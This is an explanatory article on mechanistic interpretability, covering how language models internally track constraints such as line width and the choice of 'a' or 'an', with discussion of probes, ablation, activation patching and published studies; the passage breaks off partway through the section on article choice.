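# How language models satisfy constraints internally: the interpretability evidence

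## What the question means and how it is tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model writes by producing one token, adding it to the text and computing the next. A *constraint* is any condition the output must meet. The prompt may state it ("answer in French"), or the text may only imply it, as when every earlier line of a document breaks before the eightieth character. Models meet many constraints of both kinds, though nobody wrote code for them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, try to find out how models do this.

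Suppose a model is given the prompt "Describe the sea in one sentence without using the word *water*" and answers "Grey waves roll in and break against the harbour wall." The ban only starts to matter some tokens into the answer, at a point like "a vast stretch of salt", where the text so far makes "water" a likely next word. Perhaps some component carries the ban from the prompt to that point and lowers the score of "water" by more than the sea context raises it. Perhaps earlier word choices steer the sentence away from any such point. Or text that follows "without using" may just have looked different in the training data, and nothing in the network represents a ban. Any of these could produce the same answer, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one happened.

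Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, which may include a statement that "water" is not allowed. Anyone can read this text, and it goes back into the model as input. The question here is what happens inside the network, in the vectors computed between the input and the next token.

### From prompt to next token

Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, begin by replacing each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, the *residual stream*, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

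x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

The layers only add to the vector, so the last vector is the sum of the starting vector and what each component added. Researchers can therefore ask how much any one component contributed.

Only attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, which determine how much it reads from each. Separate matrices determine what it copies. A feed-forward layer, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. In the sea example, a head could copy information about the ban to the position after "salt", and a feed-forward layer could use it to lower the probability of one particular word.

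After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, giving token k the probability exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The model keeps the ban on "water" by giving that word a low score relative to other tokens at every step of the answer.

At each position, the network can use what it computed at any earlier position, but not at later ones. It can therefore compute something at an early position that becomes useful only further on in the text.

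### The objective and the mechanism

Training adjusts the weights to lower one number, the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over the training text. This loss is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that actually came next. The formula has no terms for line widths, rhymes or bans, and it doesn't specify what computation the model should use to lower the loss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

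People sometimes argue straight from the objective to the mechanism: the model only predicts the next token, therefore it cannot follow a rule or look ahead. This does not follow, and some of the sharpest critics of next-token training explain why. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point to the chain rule of probability:

P(r₁, r₂, r₃ | prompt) = P(r₁ | prompt) × P(r₂ | prompt, r₁) × P(r₃ | prompt, r₁, r₂)

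and so on for longer answers. A good enough next-token predictor can reproduce any distribution over texts, including texts whose authors planned every line. But that only concerns what a predictor could express. What training actually finds is an empirical matter.

Barez and colleagues recount how two groups, in 2015 and 2016, inspected single neurons in recurrent networks, an older design, and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation and line length. These neurons are "emergent" in the sense that training produced them and no programmer specified them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the word in another sense, for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. The two senses can apply separately. A line-length neuron in a small network is unprogrammed but has little to do with size, while an ability that appears only in large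 models might rest on a bigger store of memorised examples. The question of whether logic "emerged in training" uses the first sense.

### Why next-token training can reward preparation

The loss at each position depends only on the next token, so it may seem odd that a network would ever compute something for later use. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show where the incentive comes from. Write ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, and θᵢ for the weights as they act at position i (in practice the same weights serve everywhere). Position j draws on earlier positions through attention, so ℓⱼ depends on what those positions computed. The gradient, which sets the direction in which training moves each weight, is then a double sum:

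total gradient = the sum, over every i and every j ≥ i, of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

Terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i, while terms with j > i change what position i computes so that a later prediction improves, even if the prediction at i does not.

This makes preparation possible but doesn't show that it happens. Wu and colleagues distinguish *pre-caching*, where a position computes something useless for its own prediction because later positions use it, from *breadcrumbs*, where the features that help the present prediction also happen to help later ones. To measure the difference, they trained "myopic" models with all the j > i terms deleted.

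The first experiment used a task that practically requires pre-caching. Each position receives a random number x. Usually the model only has to output that number, but with probability p it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions. A two-layer model can do this well if every position computes its own sine in advance. A model given ordinary training learned to do this. At p = 0.3 its loss was 0.003, against 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for one that always outputs zero. Ordinary training produced the same solution even at p = 0.01, where about nine in ten of the sines are never used in a later prediction.

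The evidence for pre-caching was much weaker in ordinary language. A 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 design reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not look at earlier positions reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which suggests breadcrumbs. However, pre-caching became more important with size among models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Those models are small by current standards, and the experiment does not show how far the trend continues.

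Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger gap. Their tiny models, trained on children's stories, reached a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. The two results are hard to compare because the data and models differ. Rofin and colleagues also stopped later losses from training the matrices that prepare earlier positions for attention, which Wu and colleagues left trainable, and this may account for some of the extra loss. Simple grammar hardly needed pre-caching, since parts of speech were about as easy to read from the myopic models' activations as from the normal models'.

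Useless features can also form without any preparation. The model applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at one position tends to appear at others where it does nothing. Rofin and colleagues call this *circuit sharing*. In one of their toy tasks, the first half of the sequence is random and the second half repeats the token that was most frequent in the first. Tracking the most frequent token so far doesn't help predict the first half, yet models represent it there, and the representation is most fragile when both pre-caching and circuit sharing are blocked. Finding a constraint represented at some position is therefore weak evidence that the model is preparing there to satisfy it.

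The same team looked at Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The map drew more on features that mainly affect the very next prediction than on features that mainly affect later ones. They read this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. However, the result is an average over general text, so planning that happens only in rare places, such as the start of a rhyming line, would barely change it.

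### The case that correct text weakens the pressure

During training, the model always predicts each token from the correct preceding text, not from its own earlier predictions. This is called *teacher-forcing*, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that it can remove the signal that would teach a model to look ahead.

Their test is a graph in which d paths run outward from a start node and one of them ends at a goal. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the start and the goal, and the answer is the path between them. Only the first step is difficult, because once the correct first node is visible, the model can find each later node by looking up the previous one in the list of edges. They call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its cues from its trainer. The model soon fits all the later tokens this way and then learns nothing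 more from them about how a path relates to its goal, so it has to learn the whole search from the first token alone.

Models that fitted 200,000 training graphs perfectly chose the right path on new graphs about one time in d, no better than guessing. When Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answers, so that each path ran from goal to start, even models trained from scratch solved the task. So the networks could express the solution, but left-to-right training failed to find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that stories pose a similar problem. Given the conflict and the backstory, a model can fit the resolution by simple deduction, and may never learn that the author had to decide on the backstory first.

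Researchers disagree about how far this finding generalizes. Frydenlund's *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* showed that models can learn the task with teacher-forcing after all. A follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), attributes the failure to excess supervision and to a task too minimal to break into smaller, learnable pieces.

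In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reproduced the failure on two-path graphs, where accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used. They then tried binary trees, where the lookup no longer works because every node forks. Models trained on ordinary next-token prediction began to learn this task, and they improved with more data and larger size. Training models to predict several tokens at once still worked better in most settings. It raised accuracy from 10.4% to as much as 87.5% on 3-SAT, a puzzle of finding true/false values that satisfy a formula, but only from 60.3% to 64.9% on Countdown, an arithmetic game.

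Myopia and teacher forcing aside, the pressure to prepare probably varies between constraints. Training keeps supplying a signal to prepare if the model faces the same choice repeatedly and the correct text so far reveals little about it, but may not if the choice comes only once and the rest is then easy to infer from the text.

### Three hypotheses

Suppose a model obeys the ban on the word "water" nine times in ten. One explanation, *surface association only*, is that the network has learned which outputs tend to follow which prompts and has no internal variable that represents the constraint. If so, compliance should depend on familiar wording and drop when someone rephrases the ban or bans an unusual word. Researchers who look for a representation of the constraint should find nothing, or find something they can alter without changing compliance.

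If training has instead produced a *dedicated mechanism* for each kind of constraint, researchers should be able to identify a set of components that handles, say, line width. These components should work on many different texts, and altering them should move the line breaks in a predictable direction. Damaging these components should not affect how the model handles forbidden words.

The boldest claim is that models have *one general constraint check*, a shared part of the network that represents whether the output meets whatever condition is in force. Altering it should shift compliance with many kinds of constraint at once, including kinds the researchers did not use to find it. The obvious candidate is a claimed instruction-following direction inside several models, and the hard test for it is whether its effect extends to those other kinds of constraint.

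Different accounts may hold for different constraints, and the border between association and mechanism is not sharp. For example, an attention head might respond to the phrase "without using" by lowering the score of whatever word follows it in the prompt. This computation is so simple that it could be called an association, but it behaves like a rule because it would work even for words that no training text ever banned. "Logic" here should refer to this ability to generalize to new inputs, not to how complicated the computation is.

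### Encoded is not the same as used

A toy model shows a problem that most of the methods have to deal with. Its hidden state consists of two numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 if the text is about the sea and 0 if not. The second, h₂, is 1 if the prompt bans "water" and 0 if not. The model's score for "water" is 2h₁, which does not depend on h₂.

| About the sea (h₁) | Ban in prompt (h₂) | Score for "water" | Score with h₂ set to 0 |
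|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A classifier that reads h₂ detects the ban with perfect accuracy, so the model *encodes* the ban. But the model does not *use* this information, since deleting h₂ changes no score and the model favours "water" in sea texts whether or not the prompt forbids the word. Setting h₁ to 0 would make the model comply, even though h₁ has nothing to do with bans.

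If we add a third number, h₃, that copies h₂, and make the score 2h₁ − 2·max(h₂, h₃), the model obeys the ban, because a sea text with a ban scores 0. Setting h₂ to 0 still doesn't change the score, because h₃ keeps the same value. Only setting both to 0 brings the score back to 2. The lack of change correctly indicated that the two-number model didn't use h₂, but it is misleading here, and a researcher studying a real network doesn't know in advance which case applies.

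### The methods and where each goes wrong

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels as a control and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. Probes for future words need particular care because they can succeed even when the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, where a probe could probably predict many of the later tokens.

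*Steering* adds a chosen vector to the activations and checks whether the output changes as predicted. It tests cause and effect, but h₁ in the toy model shows that a vector can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reason. A direction that steers a behaviour may also be only part of how the model represents it. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusals, which a model may represent across several layers and components.

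*Ablation* removes a component or a direction to see what the model can no longer do. For a direction w, the usual recipe subtracts the part of the activation h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the behaviour breaks, something in the removed part mattered. If the behaviour survives, a redundant copy like h₃ may have preserved it. Removal is also rarely precise, and can leave traces of the property or remove other information too.

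In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on two prompts, one with the ban and one without, and copy a single activation from the first run into the second. If "water" becomes less likely, that activation carries the ban in a form the model uses. Patching tests whether an activation is enough to produce the effect, whereas ablation tests whether it is needed. But researchers have to choose which layer, position and component to patch, and finding no effect in one place is little evidence about the others.

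Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers using the most detailed method look for *features*, directions or units that respond to one recognisable property. A *transcoder* is an auxiliary network that imitates a feed-forward layer using a list of features, nearly all of them zero on any given input; a cross-layer transcoder writes its output to several layers. By tracing how strongly each active feature raises the others and the final logits, researchers obtain a *circuit*, a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. Hanna and Ameisen note that the computed effects are exact only while attention patterns and normalisation are held fixed. This leaves a gap in explaining constraints, because a circuit can show that information about a ban reached a position and what it did there, but not why an attention head moved it there. People also have to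 label the features by reading examples, so they need to check the circuit with interventions.

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for constraints on a word that is still several tokens away, as in rhymed verse. *Forward planning* means that an internal representation of the later word causes the model to write it. *Backward planning* means that the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" by the time it has processed "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital.

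### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to line widths, rhymes, refusals and the other constraints. The answers to the first three should be yes for both a dedicated mechanism and a general check, but the answer to the fourth should be yes only for a general check.

1. Is the constraint encoded? A probe with a proper control can settle this, and so can a feature that responds reliably to the constraint.
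2. Is the encoding used? This takes an intervention with a predicted effect on the output, and preferably two different kinds, since they fail in different ways.
3. Does the mechanism hold across inputs? The intervention has to work on other texts and other wordings. A circuit from a single prompt leaves this open.
4. Is the mechanism shared with other constraints? Researchers have to alter the mechanism for one constraint and measure compliance with another. They also have to rule out plain damage, because a model that can no longer write coherent text will break every constraint at once, and from the outside that looks much like the loss of a general check.

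## Keeping text within a line width

Emails, source code, scanned articles and court rulings often come as plain text with a fixed maximum line width, where each line breaks after the last word that fits. A language model trained on such text has to predict these breaks, although the width isn't given in the text. The model's input is only a sequence of numbers that stand for tokens of different lengths, without page layout or individual characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, predicts the breaks.

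Suppose the width is 60 characters and the current line is "The fishing boats had all come home by evening, so the". That is 54 characters, which leaves room for 6. The word "harbour" takes 8 with the space before it, which would bring the total to 62, so the line must break. The word "docks" takes 6 and would fit exactly. To decide whether to break the line, the model must use the width, the count so far and the length of a word it has not written yet.

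Earlier lines give only a range for the line width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in the archival version of the paper, print a prompt with its character counts. The first line has 49 characters, and adding the word "the" would have taken it to 53, so the width is between 49 and 52. The second line doesn't narrow this range. The third line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would take it to 51, which exceeds the intended width of 50. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits because it ends at 46. Haiku gave a line break a probability of 0.79 in the aluminum version. Some doubt is reasonable, since "aluminum" would fit if the width were 51 or 52. The researchers did not establish how close the model comes to the best possible inference about the width.

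The larger tests used ordinary prose, stripped of its line breaks and wrapped again at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. By the third line, Haiku predicted breaks in the right places with high probability at every width, which memorising a few common line lengths would not explain.

### Counting characters from tokens

The team first tried using only probes and patching and made little progress. They had trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, and they had not expected the line width to appear only at the newline tokens. A crosscoder helped. It is a relative of the transcoder that describes several layers with one list of features, in this case 10 million. Dozens of these features looked vaguely related to newlines, and their roles became clear only when the team measured them on the rewrapped text.

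The computation starts from the token vectors, which already reflect how many characters each token has. To get the count, the model must add up the lengths of all tokens since the last newline. In an idealised version, a single attention head could do this. It puts all its attention on the newline by default, and each later token takes away a small share α. If the newline contributes nothing and each token contributes a vector in direction v proportional to its length, the output after n tokens is

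α (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) v

where ℓⱼ is the length of token j. The size of this vector is proportional to the character count. But a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the scheme only works for lines of up to 1/α tokens.

Haiku's heads are cruder, and each does part of the counting. One head in the first layer attends only to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, and its output there promotes counts of 5 to 20 characters and suppresses counts of 30 to 80. Further along the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Once none is left on the newline, its default estimate is 40 characters, roughly eight tokens of five characters each. If the tokens it attends to are short, its output shifts towards 10 to 35, and if they are long, towards counts above 40. Other heads shift their attention away from the newline at other points in the line.

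So the model mostly estimates the character count from the number of tokens, then corrects for their lengths. If each word and the comma in the fishing-boat line is one token, the line has 12 tokens, and the average of about 4.5 characters per token gives 54, which happens to be exactly right. A line of long words would need a much larger correction.

The five most important heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97, because the second-layer heads build on the first estimate. Gurnee and colleagues left the feed-forward layers out of this analysis because attention heads affected the count about four times as much. That choice is sensible, but it leaves part of the mechanism unexplained.

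### Why the count lies on a curve

Averaging the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 gives 150 points in a high-dimensional space. Six directions account for 95% of the variation between these points, and within those six dimensions the points follow a twisting curve that resembles a helix. This curve is a one-dimensional *manifold*. A manifold is a shape that looks like flat space up close, as a short stretch of bent wire looks straight. The curve is one-dimensional because a single number, the character count, specifies a position on it, even though it bends through six dimensions.

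Ten features cover the curve. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges get wider at higher counts. On the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, one active feature covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65. Because the ranges overlap, the relative strength of two neighbouring features gives a finer estimate of the count than either alone. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

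The model stores the count along a gently twisting curve, but a straight direction can follow that curve quite well. This is why a linear probe that predicts the count as a single number reaches an R² of 0.985 after the second layer. That score alone might wrongly suggest that the model stores the count along one straight direction.

If the model represented the count along a straight line, as the length of a vector, the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale their vectors between steps, which removes most of the information in the length. Vectors along a curve can all have about the same length and still be far enough apart to distinguish.

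The other disadvantage appears when the model compares the count with the width. Attention heads compare two vectors with a dot product. For counts on a number line, the dot product of count n and width k is proportional to n × k. This product is 3,240 for a line with 54 of 60 characters written and 9,000 for a line with 90 of 100 written, even though the first has 6 characters left and the second has 10. No threshold on the product can therefore be used to tell when a line is nearly full.

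A circle works better. Place the count n at an angle of 2n degrees, do the same for the width k, and let the head rotate the count by 10 degrees, which corresponds to five characters. The dot product is then

cos(2(k − n − 5)°)

This value is largest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. At width 60, it is 0 after 10 characters, 0.978 after 49 and 0.999 after 54, so this circle barely separates 11 remaining characters from 6. A second circle that turns 10 degrees per character separates them clearly, with values of 0.5 and 0.985. But the second circle repeats every 36 characters, so the slower circle is still needed to determine which turn it is on.

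The real curve is close to a combination of circles like the two in this simplified example. Gurnee and colleagues tested a description built from waves of different frequencies, and it explained at most 10% less of the variation than the best possible description with the same number of dimensions. Because the model squeezes many counts into few dimensions, the similarity between two counts falls as they move apart, becomes negative, then rises slightly again. Softmax keeps these weak false matches from attracting much attention.

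Some evidence from other tasks also suggests that such curves matter for behaviour. Feucht, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted curved shapes to activations and steered along them. The outputs changed much as they do when the model runs normally. Steering in a straight line between two points left the curved shape and produced unnatural outputs.

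### Sensing the edge and deciding to break

Newline tokens have separate features for the length of the line that just ended, which the model can compare with the running count. At each position, an attention head computes a *query* vector. It also computes a *key* vector for every position it can read from. The dot product of the query and a key determines how much the head attends to that key's position. In the heads the team calls boundary heads, the query depends on the current count and the key on the line width.

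Gurnee and colleagues measured how well the two curves line up before and after a boundary head transforms them. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Before the transformation, each count is most similar to the equal width, with a similarity of only about 0.25. Afterwards, each count is most similar to a slightly larger width, with a similarity close to 1. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is almost full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

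One boundary head is not enough to distinguish every distance from the edge, because the first one produces similar outputs for 5 and for 17 remaining characters. Two other heads in the layer use different shifts, and the sum of all three outputs is distinct for each distance. In the fishing-boat line, a count of 54 and a width of 60 would activate features for about 6 remaining characters.

It is less clear how the model derives one width from several earlier lines. It might use the longest line so far or an average that favours recent ones, and the researchers did not determine which. The model may also store a line's length at the newline to predict the next word rather than to prepare for the next line break. If a line ended 7 characters short of the limit, the next word probably needs more than 7 characters with its space, or it would have fitted. The model has features for this leftover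 room, which help it predict that word. The stored length could therefore be an example of what Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs.

Features that represent the space left on the line appear about a third of the way through the network and don't depend on the next word. Later features combine the remaining space with the likely next word. In the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature in the circuit becomes active when that word wouldn't fit on the line. This feature raises the score of a newline and lowers the score of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature that promotes "aluminum" and one that signals that the edge is near. Other features do the opposite when the word just fits.

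Near the end of the network, the remaining room and the length of the next token lie along almost perpendicular directions. If r is the remaining room and w the length of the next word with its space, each case is a point (r, w), and the rule is to break when

r − w < 0

A straight boundary separates the points where the word fits from those where it does not. The line breaks for "harbour", at (6, 8), but not for "docks", at (6, 6). Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text, where its AUC was 0.91, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen true break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time. Part of the error arises because Haiku doesn't always predict the right next word.

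The comparison seems to depend mainly on the most likely word. The team compared Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks, and the two differed too much for the model to be just shifting probability to the newline from every word that is too long. The team also could not fully explain how the model handles words made of several tokens.

The circuit involves a little lookahead, since a candidate for a later word influences whether a newline comes before it. This would be backward planning across a single token. But the study's interventions changed the counts, not the candidate word, so the evidence for this step comes from the computed circuit and the geometry.

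### What happens when researchers change the count

In one of two tests of the count, the team removed its main directions from one early layer. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. General damage to the model should have made other predictions much worse too. The team also compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions.

They then changed the count directly. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for some other count c:

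a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Here a is the original activation and μ_c is the average over all tokens at count c. The researchers did this in three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, setting the count on the earlier token 6 characters lower to keep the two consistent. Altering the activations only within the six-dimensional count space was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The same pair of tests on the representation of remaining characters, which needs only two dimensions, also gave the expected results. A break is appropriate when too few characters remain for " aluminum.", which takes ten with its space and full stop. The researchers could raise or lower the newline's probability by changing the represented number of remaining characters.

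Together, the tests show that Haiku encodes the count and uses it, whereas the toy model's output does not depend on h₂, even though a probe can read it. The evidence is uneven because the ablations cover many texts but the precise substitutions come from a single prompt.

### Characters that disrupt the count

A further test was based on how the counting heads behave in other texts. In git diffs, which list changes between two versions of a file, some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous newline attended to the characters @@ instead. These characters mark the start of a section, so it can be useful to start the count there. The team predicted that @@ would also interfere with counting in ordinary prose.

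When researchers inserted @@ into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length, the relevant attention heads attended to it and the model's newline prediction broke down. They then tried 180 different two-character sequences in the same places. Most lowered the newline's probability moderately but left it as the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of these also come from code or act as separators, such as >>, }} and ||. Pairs that drew more attention away from the newline also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

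The effect also appeared in prompts that ask directly which of two pieces of text is shorter. With @@ inserted, the model's choice depended on the length of the text after the marker. When that text was longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative as shorter. The order of the options made no difference.

The researchers found this error by reasoning from the proposed mechanism, which is strong support for it. The error also shows that the model measures from whatever its heads treat as the start of a line, which is nearly always a newline but occasionally something else. The rule is therefore inexact, but it generalizes to new texts and a wide range of widths.

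### Attempts to reproduce the result in open models

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on the same model. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a web report from T-Tech, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same representation in models anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction was a newline where a line break belonged. They also trained linear probes at every layer to predict the character count.

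| Model | Correct at true breaks | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across sizes | 0.363 | 6 |

In several models, the average activations formed a smooth curve ordered by character count, as in Haiku. Sinii and Balagansky also found features that were most active in particular stretches of the line. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B peaked near 62 characters. In each of the three models they examined this way, the twenty features that varied most with position had peaks covering almost the whole line. Using only the selected features, they nearly reproduced the curve in Llama and Gemma 2, but did less well in GPT-2.

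The open models differed from Haiku in other details. In Haiku the count is already clear after the first two layers, but none of the open models had its best probe there. Three directions captured about 94% to 98% of the variation in the stronger open models, while six captured 95% in Haiku. Even the largest GPT-2 performed poorly, and much worse than the far smaller Pythia-410m. The researchers suggest that training data and exposure to formatted text explain this better than size does, which is plausible, but they did not test it by training models on different data.

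The experiments used only one width, 150, so the remaining room is always 150 minus the count, and probing cannot show which of the two the model represents. T-Tech's web version reports that in the stronger models the curve completes a turn about every 155 characters. This is close to the wrapping width, but results from one width cannot show whether the period would change with the width. The accuracy measure also ignores breaks in the wrong places, and a model can miss a break because it predicted a shorter word, even if its count is right.

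More importantly, Sinii and Balagansky did not intervene on the activations, and they describe the probe results as correlational. A readable count evidently isn't enough for good line breaking. In the table, the count is slightly easier to read from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, yet the larger model gets far more breaks right.

*Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (Sinii, 2026), an earlier draft by one of the same researchers, has placeholder text instead of findings, so it is not a second reproduction. The open-model work makes it much less likely that curved counts are peculiar to Haiku. It provides little evidence about whether other models rotate these curves to find the edge of a line or use them to determine when to break it. Gurnee and colleagues have published circuits for a line-breaking prompt in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, which could be a starting point for the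 missing interventions.

The third of the four questions, whether the mechanism holds across inputs, has a good answer for Haiku and a partial one for other models. In Haiku, count and width stay aligned across a wide range of widths, and the same heads work with other separators, such as double newlines or vertical bars. How the model handles documents whose width changes partway through is still untested.

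### Other counts and stated limits

The comparison prompts show that some of the parts that count characters serve purposes other than line breaking. Even within line breaking, the model uses partly different heads to measure the line width and to count characters in the current line.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar geometry in other ordered quantities in Gemma 2 and Qwen3. Bracket depth and table columns each varied mostly along one dimension. Indentation occupied two or three dimensions, and the size of numbers occupied four or five with no clear order. The bracket result is weaker than it seems, because the average activations for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and mainly depth 0 differed. Probes for bracket depth also reached at least 99% accuracy on their training data but only 53% to 57% on new data.

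Few model components served several of these tasks. Four features in the smaller Gemma model ranked highly for more than one task, but they mostly marked the beginning of a structure, such as the first row or zero indentation. No attention head in any model ranked in the top twenty for reshaping the geometry on all four tasks. This is only indirect evidence against a shared mechanism, because Bassi and Tomar measured how changing activations affected probes, not the text the models wrote. On the fourth question, line breaking looks like a dedicated skill built from a general kind of representation.

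In wrapped text, the boundary heads get the line width from the newline tokens, which carry the lengths of earlier lines. When a model is instructed to "keep every line under 60 characters", its answer starts with no earlier lines to measure. The limit exists only as a written number, and some other part of the model would have to convert it into a form that can be compared with the running count. The existing mechanism might then work as it does in wrapped text, and once the model has written a few lines of the right length, its own newlines could supply the width. The line-breaking study did not test any of this.

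In wrapped text, keeping to the width is accurate prediction because the document does break there, whereas an instruction can also ask for something that would be unlikely in similar training text. The aluminum prompt contains a mild version of this conflict. "Aluminum" is the natural next word but doesn't fit on the line, so the model has to delay it, though only by one token. Patching could show whether a written limit of 60 characters produces the same width representation as a series of 60-character lines. Probes for character-count and word-count instructions give more direct evidence about stated limits.

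## Choosing "a" or "an" for a noun not yet written

When a model breaks a line before "aluminum", its choice of token depends on a word it hasn't written yet. The choice between "a" and "an" also depends on the next word. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" because the noun will probably be "accountant", whereas "Someone who heals sick pets is" needs "a" for "veterinarian". The line-breaking experiments changed the character count but never the candidate word. In experiments on "a" and "an", researchers have changed the model's representation of the upcoming noun and checked whether the article changes with it.

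### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen call planning *latent* when it happens inside the network rather than in written-out reasoning. For a prompt of n tokens, the model's representation of a later word must both cause the model to write that word at position n + k, where k > 1 (forward planning), and cause it to write preceding text that the word fits (backward planning).

"An accountant" has k = 2, the smallest value the definition allows, because with k = 1 the word would just be the next token. One representation of "accountant" has to cause both the noun and the "an" before it.

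Decoding a later word satisfies neither condition. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a probe might find "Austin" in the activations at "Texas", but the model might not use it and instead look up the capital again after "is". Hanna and Ameisen found a real example. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduces an animal. From the last token of the prompt, a probe could predict the animal fairly well in some models. But when the researchers replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to that animal. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports a similar gap in poetry. Many models encode a coming rhyme at the line break, but only one of those tested clearly used it there.

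Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, define forward and backward planning slightly differently. Forward planning creates a representation of the goal word, and backward planning uses that representation to generate the words leading up to that word. They call planning *successful* if the representation causally affects the goal word and the words leading up to it make it more likely. An article easily meets the second requirement, because "an" makes any noun that starts with a consonant sound very unlikely to come next.

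### How often models choose "an"

Hanna and Ameisen had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet generate descriptions of professions and objects, which they filtered by hand and rewrote where necessary. Of the 458 final descriptions, 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". Each prompt started with a completed example, such as a description of a therapist, so that the model being tested would continue in the same format. They tested five models from the open Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

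A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time on these prompts, so the researchers measured recall separately for each article. Recall for "an" is the share of "an" cases in which the model predicts "an". All five models had recall above 0.8 for "a". The two smallest had zero recall for "an" because they always predicted "a". Recall for "an" rose through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and passed 0.8 only at 14 billion.

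When the researchers supplied the correct article, models generally produced the intended noun more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the smaller models know the noun, but it is not conclusive, because "an" is itself a hint about the noun.

### From "accountant" to "an"

The researchers used transcoders to trace which features influenced the choice of article. In the 14-billion-parameter model's circuit for the financial-records prompt, features for "accountant" are already active at the word "is". They feed into features that promote the word "accountant", which in turn activate features that promote "an". The "accountant" features seem simply to represent the word and are not specific to planning.

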